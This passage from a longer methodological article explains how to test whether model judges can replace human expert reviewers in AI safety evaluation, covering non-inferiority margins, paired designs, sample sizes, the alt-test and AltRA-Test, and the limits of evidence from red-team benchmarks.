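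*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, bases its margin on how much people disagree. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls too far. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If *A* is the agreement among the humans, corrected for chance as in kappa, the margin for a panel of three is 0.1 × (1 − *A*).

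This default has a firmer basis than the labeller's price. Omar and colleagues chose it using simulations in which they knew the right answer to every item. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the humans, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They also had one real dataset with independent correct labels, images that people had classified with 94% accuracy. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

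The margin widens as human agreement falls. It is 0.01 when agreement is 0.90 and 0.08 when agreement is 0.20. Human agreement was only 0.20 on DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The judge therefore has the widest margin where people disagree most about what is dangerous. That is reasonable if the aim is to add one more typical labeller to a group that often disagrees, but expert disagreement is a poor reason for accepting more missed failures. In the simulations, random labels began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using it below 0.2. The simulations also counted a model as worse if it made more errors of any kind, but a judge could make few errors and still make them all on severe failures.

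Some thresholds are minimum scores rather than margins. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that turns interviews with experts into written standards and then builds model judges to apply them. They count a judge as successfully calibrated when its F1 score against the experts' agreed labels exceeds 0.70. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures. They justify 0.70 by saying it indicates "moderate agreement for most everyday tasks".

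This threshold applies to a single score, whereas a margin limits the difference between two protocols. Whether 0.71 is a good score depends on how well a single expert would score against the same labels, as with the judges that agreed with psychologists 64% of the time. Judges that make very different errors can also meet the threshold. For example, a judge that raises no false alarms can reach 0.70 while missing 46 of every 100 failures.

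Goldfarb and colleagues first applied the pipeline to AI news reporting, where their judges scored well above the threshold, with 0.81 for classifying sources, 0.97 for spotting state-controlled outlets and 0.86 for judging neutrality. But the threshold is part of a general method that the team intends to extend to healthcare, defence and finance, where missing 46 failures in a hundred would matter much more.

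A specific margin is not hard to write down. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose among options supplied by a user. In an analysis written before the runs, they list a margin of two percentage points of accuracy for their tests with typing errors. A safety team could state its margin the same way, using sensitivity instead of accuracy.

### A model as one of two tender reviewers

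*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) comes close to a full non-inferiority argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The paper's safety case concerns government tenders, in which suppliers compete for a public contract. Two people normally score each submission independently on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss the submission or a third person settles the difference.

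In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two reviewers. It received the submission, the policy documents and the scoring rules. The team chose not to train it on past decisions, because it could then have agreed with human reviewers just by imitating them. No one can say for certain what the correct score for a tender is, so the claim in the safety case is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

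Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic tenders based on historical scoring rules. Two humans, and a human paired with the model, assessed the same tenders under the same procedure. The average inconsistency rate was 3.0% for the human pair and 2.8% for the mixed pair. They define the added risk as the mixed pair's rate minus the human pair's, which gives −0.2 percentage points. They report with 95% confidence that the mixed pair's inconsistency stayed below a predefined threshold of 5%, and conclude that the process "can be safely adopted", with continued monitoring.

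The case follows good practice in naming the reference protocol, giving both protocols the same material and stating a limit. But the team compares the wrong figure with that limit. The team's general template tests whether the difference between two systems, Δ, is no larger than a margin, δ. In the tender case they enter 2.8% as Δ, but that is the mixed pair's own rate, and the difference is −0.2 points.

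As a result, the test against the threshold doesn't use the human pair's result. If the humans had been inconsistent in only 0.5% of cases, a mixed pair at 2.8% would have been more than five times as inconsistent and would still have passed. If the 5% were read as a margin on the difference between the pairs, the human pair's result would count, but inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8%. Lee and colleagues do not derive the 5% from the harm an inconsistent decision does to a supplier or the public, so neither reading has a justification.

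The claim of 95% confidence is also doubtful if the rate is a share of cases. If 2.8% stands for about six inconsistent cases out of 200 tenders, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is about 5.8%, above the 5% threshold. Even five cases would give a limit slightly above 5%. A common approximation puts the limit for six cases at almost exactly 5%, so the conclusion could depend on which formula the analyst used. However, 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number, so the rate may instead be an average over several scores per tender. If each tender contributed many separate scores, the uncertainty might be smaller.

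Testing the difference itself would have been better. If we treat the rates as shares of 200 cases and the two pairs as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 3.1 points. The mixed pair may be more consistent than the humans or inconsistent twice as often. The interval fits within a five-point margin but not a two-point one, so the conclusion depends on the choice of margin, which nobody has justified.

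A more serious problem with the inconsistency rate is that two reviewers can agree on the wrong score. A second reviewer who simply copied the first one's scores would bring the rate down to zero. Disagreement is useful in this process because it sends a case to discussion or to a third person. Suppose a human reviewer overlooks a breach of the rules because the submission is well written. A second human might notice the breach, and the disagreement would bring it to light. If a model replaces the second human and misses the breach for the same reason, the two scores agree, the inconsistency rate falls and the breach goes through.

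The safety case therefore overstates its evidence, which shows only that the mixed pair was inconsistent about as often as the human pair on these synthetic tenders. Testing whether the mixed pair awards contracts as safely and fairly would require tenders with known faults and a limit on how many more of those faults the new process may miss. The limit would also have to suit the agency's workload. For an agency that handles 1,000 tenders a year, a margin of five percentage points on the difference in inconsistency rates would allow 50 more inconsistent decisions annually.

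## Designing and sizing the comparison

In the first example, the chemists and the model judge graded separate batches of harmful answers, but it is usually better for both to grade the same batch. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a stroke study that works this way. Every patient gets two ward rounds on the same day, one at the bedside and one by telemedicine, and the investigators test whether the remote assessments are non-inferior.

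### The paired table

Suppose a developer has 400 answers that it knows to be harmful, and both protocols grade all of them. (The figures here are invented, as are those in later examples that name no source.)

| | Judge catches | Judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts catch** | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| **Experts miss** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 360 | 40 | 400 |

Each protocol catches 360 of the 400 failures, a sensitivity of 90%. The two protocols disagree on 40 answers, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Let *c* be the number that only the experts catch, *b* the number that only the judge catches, and *n* the number of failures. The judge's loss of sensitivity is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, which is zero here.

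Only the discordant pairs affect the difference between *c* and *b*. If both protocols had caught the 20 answers that both missed, each sensitivity would rise to 95%, but the loss would still be zero and just as uncertain. Agreements matter only because they count towards *n*. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* likewise notes that when two medical tests agree, they should lead to the same treatment, so swapping one for the other changes nothing for that patient.

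To find the uncertainty, score each answer +1 if only the experts catch it, −1 if only the judge does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the loss, *L*. The squared score is 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so its average is the discordance, *d*, the share of failures on which the protocols disagree. The variance of the estimated loss is therefore (*d* − *L*²)/*n*, and the 95% interval is

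*L* ± 1.96 × √((*d* − *L*²)/*n*).

With 40 disagreements in 400 answers, *d* is 0.10 and the interval runs from −3.1 to 3.1 percentage points. Two separate batches of 400 gave an interval of about −4 to 4, so the paired study is more precise with half as many answers. This is because the two protocols tend to make errors on the same answers. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 18% of the answers and the interval would be as wide as with separate batches. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared language models that had answered the same benchmark questions. Across 40 comparisons, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

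### When disagreements are few

The simple interval is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. If the protocols agree on all 50 answers in a small study, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the judge is certain to lose nothing. A score interval avoids this by measuring how surprising the data would be under each possible true loss. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe the standard pair of methods, a score test by Nam and a matching interval by Tango. For 50 answers with no disagreement, Tango's interval extends to a loss of 7.1 points. Even perfect agreement on 50 failures is therefore too little evidence for a five-point margin, and a developer would need perfect agreement on at least 73.

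Exact methods calculate probabilities directly instead of relying on a large-sample approximation, but they can be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. They studied McNemar's test, which is used to check whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain. Like Fisher's test in the first example, McNemar's test cannot establish non-inferiority.

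Researchers still treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two evaluations are equivalent, although it can't show this. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) found no significant difference between a model judge and human graders in 14 of 15 McNemar tests, and takes this as validation of the judge without setting a margin. By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared ways of reducing bias in model judges using 400 paired verdicts. It advises readers to interpret a non-significant result as "no evidence of effect at n=400".

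*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much can remain uncertain after 50 paired verdicts. Afrasyab deleted part of a user's message to a chatbot, then asked model judges and clinicians whether the chatbot's answer took proper account of the missing information. GPT-5.5 passed 17 answers that the stricter of two independent clinicians failed, and failed only one that this clinician passed. Its pass rate was 32 points higher, with an interval from 18 to 46, so it was clearly more lenient. Grok 4.3 passed five answers that the more lenient clinician failed, and failed seven that this clinician passed. Grok's pass rate was 4 points lower, but the interval ran from −18 to 9, which is too wide to support a five-point claim. Compared with the stricter clinician, Grok's pass rate was 14 points higher.

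### How many failures the study needs

Before starting, the developer should work out how many failures would give a good judge a fair chance of passing. If the judge is truly as sensitive as the experts, the number is

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × *d* / Δ²,

where Δ is the non-inferiority margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a judge whose loss equals the margin to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives the study 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing a judge that loses nothing. With 10% discordance and a margin of five points, *n* is (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 420 failures.

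| Margin | Failures needed at 5% discordance | At 10% | At 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 53 | 105 | 189 |
| 5 points | 210 | 420 | 757 |
| 2 points | 1,310 | 2,630 | 4,730 |
| 0.5 points | 21,000 | 42,000 | 75,700 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of failures the study needs. With only 50 failures and 10% discordance, the interval extends almost nine points either way, so the study couldn't support a five-point claim even if the two protocols tied. If the judge is truly two points worse than the experts, only three points of the margin remain, and the study needs about 1,160 failures instead of 420.

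The developer rarely knows the discordance in advance. A pilot study can suggest a value, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes how to revise the sample size while a study is running. The revision need not favour either protocol, because counting disagreements does not reveal which one is ahead. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and programs give about half the correct sample size if the user applies a tempting but wrong adjustment for pairing. In one example, they gave 515 instead of 1,028.

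A British study of breast screening did this kind of planning. Two people normally read each mammogram. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google. Their simulations showed that 200 women with cancer would give 80% power for a five-point margin. Because cancer is rare, they selected 25,000 women from each of two screening centres to get 200 with cancer at each.

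After exclusions, the study had 723 women with cancer, counting cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram. Sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with AI (95% interval −0.7 to 3.2), well within the margin. The width of that interval implies the two arms gave different results for only about 7% of cancers. The arms had much in common, since both used the same first reader's decision and sent disputed cases to human arbitrators. A model that replaced the whole human process would probably differ from it more often and need a larger study.

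### Finding enough rare failures

If one output in 1,000 is a failure, experts would have to review about 420,000 outputs from ordinary use to collect 420 failures. At the chemists' price of $50 an answer, that would cost $21 million, far more than the expert review the comparison is meant to save.

Planted failures are the cheapest remedy. The developer writes or collects 420 harmful answers, mixes them with harmless ones and has both protocols grade the mixture. Reviewing the planted answers costs $21,000, plus the cost of making them and reviewing the harmless ones. The weakness is realism. A judge may catch invented recipes but miss the ones a real system produces, and experts who notice that half the answers are dangerous may read more carefully than usual. (Planted failures also serve as a check on whether a study could detect a bad judge at all.)

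Using real outputs avoids the problem of realism, and an enriched sample reduces how many of them the experts must read. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. A cheap screen marks 2,000 outputs as suspicious, including 80 of the harmful ones. The experts read all 2,000, plus a random 2,000 of the 98,000 that the screen passed, so they read 4,000 outputs instead of 100,000. Each output in the random sample represents 49 outputs, including itself, so the developer gives it a weight of 49.

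Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. The screen missed 20 harmful outputs, and there is a 66% chance that none of them is in the random sample. If one is, it counts as 49 missed outputs, more than twice the true number. These missed failures matter most if the screen resembles the judge. A developer who used the judge itself as the screen and checked only the outputs it flagged would find that the judge had caught every failure in the sample.

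Sampling by severity concentrates expert time on the failures with the tightest margin. With the earlier margins of 5, 10 and 20 points for severe, moderate and minor failures, and 10% discordance, the study needs about 420, 105 and 26 failures respectively. The minor sample is small enough to require a score or exact method. In that example, a year of ordinary use would supply enough moderate and minor failures, but only 40 severe ones. Collecting 420 severe failures would take more than ten years, so the developer would have to plant most of them.

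Sometimes the expensive step is finding out which protocol was right, for instance by attempting a synthesis in a laboratory. The developer can then save money by checking only the cases where the protocols disagree. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a fertility trial that did this. Women had two tests for blocked fallopian tubes, and the trial randomly assigned only those with conflicting results to treatment based on one test or the other. Checking the disagreements shows a safety team how many more failures the experts caught than the judge did. To convert that count into sensitivity, the team still needs to estimate how many failures both protocols caught and how many both missed.

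### How much a clean result can prove

When harm is rare, an ordinary test set may contain no failures. Both protocols then pass every output and agree perfectly, but a judge that never flags anything would also agree with them. The result therefore can't be used to estimate sensitivity, and it may be weak evidence about the system too.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result could shift the odds that a system is dangerous, when the budget for testing is fixed. Suppose a dangerous system produces harm at rate *p* and an acceptable one at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harm, the odds that the system is dangerous are multiplied by

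((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ.

A smaller multiplier means stronger evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.07, which lowers a 50% probability of danger to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

Rearranging the formula gives Kaur's bound. With a budget of *N* prompts, a clean result can multiply the odds by τ or less only if the harm rate is above roughly −ln τ / (*N*/2). With 100,000 prompts, halving the odds requires a harm rate above about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and find other evidence.

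Kaur then compared eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, against these limits. A system with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a 0.1% harm rate, the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A system with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. If one system fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference, and 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per system.

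Kaur's audit used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the harm rates, so it doesn't measure the suites' quality. One of the suites tests for excessive refusals instead of harm. The bound also depends on how well the test separates dangerous systems from safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of skilled attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of nine. Better attacks can therefore give more evidence than thousands of extra prompts, but only if someone has measured how often they succeed against a system known to be dangerous.

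### Related prompts and several reviewers

The sample-size formula assumes that cases are independent. But test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a judge that misses one version will probably miss the others. If prompts come in families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the required number of failures from 420 to about 800.

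Large groups can increase the required sample size even more. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, as clusters. For one pair of models, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621 because the gap between them was concentrated in particular subjects. A safety study would have the same problem if its judge were weak only on questions in Portuguese, for example.

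Repeated answers to one prompt are related too. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts can elicit harm, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting related measurements as independent observations, and gives the example of a million measurements from one simulation run, which are only one observation of that simulation. Likewise, if an expert tries a hundred attacks and adapts each to the last, the attacks form one campaign and count as one observation.

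Adding reviewers does not increase the number of cases. If five chemists each grade the same 84 harmful answers, they produce 420 verdicts, but there are still only 84 failures. The developer needs to decide beforehand how to combine the five verdicts, because flagging an answer when any chemist objects gives a more sensitive reference than a majority vote. Cases can also cluster by reviewer, since a strict reviewer affects every case they read. Warren and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the arbitrated cases by the pair of readers who decided them.

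### Many categories at once

A developer who claims that a judge is non-inferior in each of ten harm categories needs enough failures in every category. With 420 failures in each, a judge as good as the experts has a 90% chance of passing any one category but only about a 35% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 90% takes about 730 failures per category, or 7,300 in all. Requiring the judge to pass on both sensitivity and specificity also lowers its overall chance of passing, but by less, because there are only two tests.

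Small categories can also lead to the opposite mistake of reading too much into chance differences. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared model and human judges on recordings with planted faults. It covered 48 combinations of fault and rating criterion, with at most eight clips each. Seven combinations initially showed significant differences, but only two remained significant under an exact paired test. In both, the humans caught all eight faults and the model caught none. Under that test, even five disagreements all in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06. The two significant results have p-values of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight clips, which would still not pass a standard correction for 48 tests.

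Pooling the categories reduces the number of cases the study needs, but it can hide a category where the cheaper evaluation does worse. Even the breast-screening study was too small for most of its subgroups. Among women imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, but only 35 of them had cancer and the interval ran from −14.3 to 0. The gap might be due to chance, but it could also be real, because fewer than 1% of the AI system's training images came from Siemens machines. A safety team that sees such a gap should collect more cases in that category before relying on the pooled result.

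### Decisions to fix in advance

A developer can adjust a judge's prompt, its underlying model and the score at which it flags an answer. Suppose a developer tries ten versions that each truly lose exactly five points. Each version has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 22% if their results are independent. The developer should therefore choose the version on one set of cases and test it on another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the same advice and adds that researchers should randomly choose the items that people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that experts commonly rate a convenience sample instead, made up of the cases that were easiest to obtain.

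Warren and colleagues set the AI system's threshold using 10,000 women from each centre, whom they removed before selecting the study sample. They also defined the exclusions beforehand. The AI system could not read 8.7% of cases, for example because of breast implants, and those women would still need two human readers. The study therefore supports replacing the second reader only in cases the AI system can read.

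Exclusions need particular care in safety work because a model judge may refuse to grade the most dangerous answers. In Afrasyab's study, the provider's biological-safety filter blocked Grok from grading two of 200 responses, and Afrasyab left them out of the totals. Hengelbrock and colleagues warn that analysing only complete pairs biases the result when missing verdicts depend on the outcome. If a judge refuses 20 of 420 harmful answers and catches 380 of the other 400, its sensitivity is 95% without the refusals but 90% if they count as misses. It makes sense to count refusals as misses if the refused answers would go through unchecked, or as catches if they would go to a chemist. The developer should write down which rule applies before seeing any verdicts.

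## Tests for replacing a human reviewer with a model

Counting missed failures requires knowing which answers are failures. Often nobody knows for certain, and the developer has only labels from several reviewers, some of which conflict. Scoring a model against the majority label gives a number that is hard to interpret, because individual reviewers don't always match the majority either. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare the model with one of the reviewers. The model passes if its labels match those of the other reviewers about as well as a person's do.

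### The alt-test, step by step

The alt-test, by Calderon and colleagues, needs at least three annotators (people who label items) and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Score the item +1 if the person fits the others better, −1 if the model does, and 0 if they tie. The average score, *d*, is the person's advantage over the model.
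3. Test whether *d* is below the margin ε, using *t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of items. If *t* is far enough below zero, the model "wins" against this person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a stricter cut-off for significance because there are several tests.
5. Pass the model if it wins against at least half the annotators.

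In an invented example, three chemists (A, B and C) and a model judge each label 100 answers as harmful or harmless. The chemists all agree on 76 answers, calling 20 harmful and 56 harmless. On each of the other 24, one chemist disagrees with the other two. A is the one who disagrees on three answers, B on nine and C on twelve. The majority label is "harmful" for eight of those 24. The judge sides with the majority on all 24 but contradicts the chemists on nine of the 76 answers they agree on.

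Take an answer that B calls harmless and everyone else, including the judge, calls harmful. With B left out, the judge matches both remaining chemists and B matches neither, so the judge does better. With A left out, the remaining two disagree, so A and the judge each match one of them and tie. On the nine answers where the judge contradicts all three chemists, every chemist does better than the judge. With ε at 0.1, the results are:

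| Chemist left out | Judge fits better | Chemist fits better | *d* | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| C | 12 | 9 | −0.03 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sets the cut-offs, with the strictest for the smallest p-value, and keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%. The judge wins against B and C but not against A, who dissents least. It passes because two wins out of three are enough.

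The nine answers on which the judge contradicted all three chemists could all be ones the chemists called harmful. The judge would then have missed 9 of the 20 answers that all three called harmful, or 45%, and the table would be the same.

With three annotators and two labels, a judge loses a comparison with an annotator only when it contradicts a unanimous panel. If two chemists flag a hazard and the third misses it, a judge that also misses it ties with all three. If only one chemist flags the hazard, a judge that misses it is scored as better than the chemist who was right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels like these, a judge that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score. This scoring makes sense when majority opinion defines the right answer, as it might for whether a joke is offensive, but not when the answer is a matter of fact, such as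 whether a synthesis works.

Ties also explain why a judge that never flags anything can pass when harmful answers are rare. To fix this, Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with a rare majority label, so that harmful and harmless answers count equally overall. In the earlier example, where 10 of 100 answers are harmful, the experts make no errors and the judge flags nothing, this weighting raises the experts' advantage from 0.1 to 0.5. The judge then fails at any margin Calderon and colleagues recommend. But the weighted test can still be lenient. When the experts make no errors, their weighted advantage is half the sum of the judge's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. If a judge missed 30% of harmful answers and raised no false alarms, the experts' advantage would be 0.15, and with enough items the judge could pass at an ε of 0.2.

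Their own data showed the effect of a common label. In one dataset, experts rated the factual consistency of news summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of the summaries had a majority score of 5. Of the six models, only Mistral-7B, a small one, also gave mostly fives. It passed on consistency, although across the whole dataset its scores correlated least with the experts' (0.12).

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on features that depend on colour, but the models did poorly on features that depend on shape, such as an irregular border. A developer should expect results to vary across kinds of harm too, and should test each kind separately.

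Here too, trying many candidates raises the chance that one passes by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alt-test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed (2,423 of 5,787). With about 56 combinations per criterion, some may have passed by chance.

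### The AltRA-Test

The alt-test runs a separate comparison for each annotator, which works badly when each person labels only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had this problem because its 288 people rated only ten pairs each. It relied instead on the share of comparisons in which the model did at least as well as the person. This summary measure has no pass mark and counts ties in the model's favour. The judge in the chemists' example would score 91% on this measure.

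The AltRA-Test, by Omar and colleagues, avoids the problem by pooling everyone's labels. It doesn't matter who gave which label, as long as each item has at least three. The test draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each. It measures how far these labels agree (*A*ₕ), then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures agreement again (*A*ₘ). The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For each sample, the test calculates

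*A*ₘ − *A*ₕ + ε, where ε = 0.1 × (3/*k*) × (1 − *A*ₕ).

Here *k* is the number of labels drawn per item, normally three. A larger panel gets a smaller margin because replacing one label in ten changes agreement less than replacing one in three. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of several hundred samples. In large studies, a model whose loss equals the margin has at most about a 5% chance of passing, twice the 2.5% allowed in drug trials.

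In the chemists' example, *A*ₕ is 0.625 and the margin is about 0.04. If the judge's nine errors are all misses, replacing one chemist with the judge lowers agreement to about 0.58. That loss of 0.05 exceeds the margin, so the judge fails this test, although it passed the alt-test. If the nine errors are all false alarms, agreement stays at about 0.62. Misses lower agreement more because they make the "harmful" label rarer, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

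Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which told the model to reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, they passed in 95 (47%). The researchers chose the best method using the same items as the test, so the higher figure may be partly due to chance.

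The outcome depended mainly on the task. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews, while none passed on four datasets, including one on the severity of hate speech and one on how lonely the writer of a text was. On the loneliness dataset, human agreement was 0.90, and the best model with the default prompt reduced it to 0.61. But in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, agreement rose when the model replaced a person, which suggests those models matched the panel's shared judgement better than another person would have.

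About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass the test. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than people, compared with 98% at 200 items. On real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 111. But these counts include items of every kind. If 5% of answers are harmful, 100 answers contain about five harmful ones, while the earlier calculation for a five-point margin on sensitivity required about 420 harmful answers.

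The test's verdict also agreed with the models' measured accuracy in 44 of 45 cases on the pictures described earlier, the one dataset with independent correct labels. But sorting pictures into ten everyday categories is easy for people, so this is weak evidence that the test works on tasks where experts overlook the same danger.

### A safety dataset with little agreement

In the DICES-350 safety dataset, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. Their agreement was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the AltRA-Test. Four of the 11 models passed the test with their best prompts: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, and Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B from Google. Gemma raised agreement slightly, to 0.22, and the other three kept it at 0.19 or 0.20. Gemini-3.7 Flash failed because it lowered agreement to 0.10 even with its best prompt.

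With ε at 0.1, the alt-test passed nine of the 11 models, including Gemini-3.7 Flash. Omar and colleagues note that nobody can tell which test was right, since the dataset has no correct labels. A developer could therefore get a different result for the same model by switching tests, which is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the results.

A pass on DICES-350 shows that a model rates safety about as well as an additional typical person from a group that seldom agrees. When people agree even less, a pass is almost no evidence that the model judges well, because random labels are no worse than human labels that are nearly random. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. Three of the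 20 real datasets had human agreement of about 0.05 or less, so passes on those three are not evidence of good judgement.

A panel can also contain groups with different views. Omar and colleagues divided the DICES raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, and tested each model within every group. Only Gemma passed in all 13. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. The researchers interpret this as a mismatch with Latinx raters that does not show up in the pooled test. The evidence is thin, because every failure was narrow and each model had 13 chances to fail. Testing within groups would still be useful to a safety team whose chemists and toxicologists, for instance, tend to notice different hazards.

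### Testing for equivalence instead

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "statistical Turing test" of whether a model can join a panel without changing its level of agreement. The researchers replace each person in turn with the model, which labels all of that person's items, and average the agreement of the resulting panels. To pass, this average must be within a set margin above or below the human panel's agreement. They set the margin by measuring how much agreement differs between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items, and multiplying that difference by a fraction such as 0.5.

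One study tested GPT-4o mini on two tasks. For film ratings, agreement was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed (p = 0.004). For judging whether politicians' statements about COVID-19 were true, agreement was 0.098 among people and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed (p = 0.155). This failure is inconclusive because the agreement scores varied too much for the test to rule out a difference larger than the margin of about 0.034.

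The truthfulness result also shows that replacing one person on a large panel can have little effect. When He and colleagues used random labels instead of the model's, agreement fell only from 0.098 to 0.090. The random labels also failed the test, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than the model's. Each panel had 43 people, and the researchers' derivation shows that the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to the size of the panel.

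Because the test is two-sided, it can reject a model for raising agreement. On DICES-350 it passed only two of the 11 models and rejected Gemma-3-12B, which raised agreement most. When Omar and colleagues simulated a two-sided version of their own test with the same margin, the share of better-than-human models that passed fell from 98% to 3%. Equivalence is the right aim for a researcher who wants to reproduce the variety of human opinion, but a developer looking for dangerous answers needs only non-inferiority.

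### Replacing one reviewer or the whole panel

In all three tests, the model replaces only one member of a panel. A pass therefore supports using the model as one reviewer among several, but developers usually want it to do all the reviewing.

Suppose each of three chemists catches 80% of harmful answers, and their misses are unrelated. If the panel flags an answer when at least two chemists object, it catches about 90%. If one objection is enough, it catches 99%. A model that also catches 80%, with unrelated misses, can replace one chemist without changing either figure. If it replaces all three, the process catches 80%, a loss of 10 or 19 points depending on the rule. Running the model three times won't recover the loss if it makes the same mistakes each time.

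Replacing even one chemist can make the panel worse if the judge tends to miss the same answers as the chemists who remain. If the judge catches and misses exactly the same answers as one of the two remaining chemists, they always vote the same way. A panel that requires two objections then catches only 80%, even though the judge is as good as the chemist it replaced.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) offers a measure suited to the larger claim, called "rater equivalence". It is the smallest number of people whose combined judgement performs as well as the model. The judge that catches 80% is equivalent to one chemist. To replace a panel of three, a developer needs a judge equivalent to at least three people, and passing the alt-test or the AltRA-Test does not establish that.

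Another weakness of the alt-test is that a judge can pass by winning against only the weaker half of the annotators. In the worked example, the judge passed without winning against A, the chemist who most often agreed with the others. Calderon and colleagues say researchers can require wins against more than half the annotators when the stakes are high. A safety team could require a win against every expert.

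A pass also doesn't guarantee that the evaluation will reach the same conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared alt-test results with the risk that a model's labels would lead a researcher to a false statistical conclusion, and found that the relationship varied from task to task. A judge could agree well with the panel and still move a failure rate across the release limit.

### Rare misses and shared mistakes

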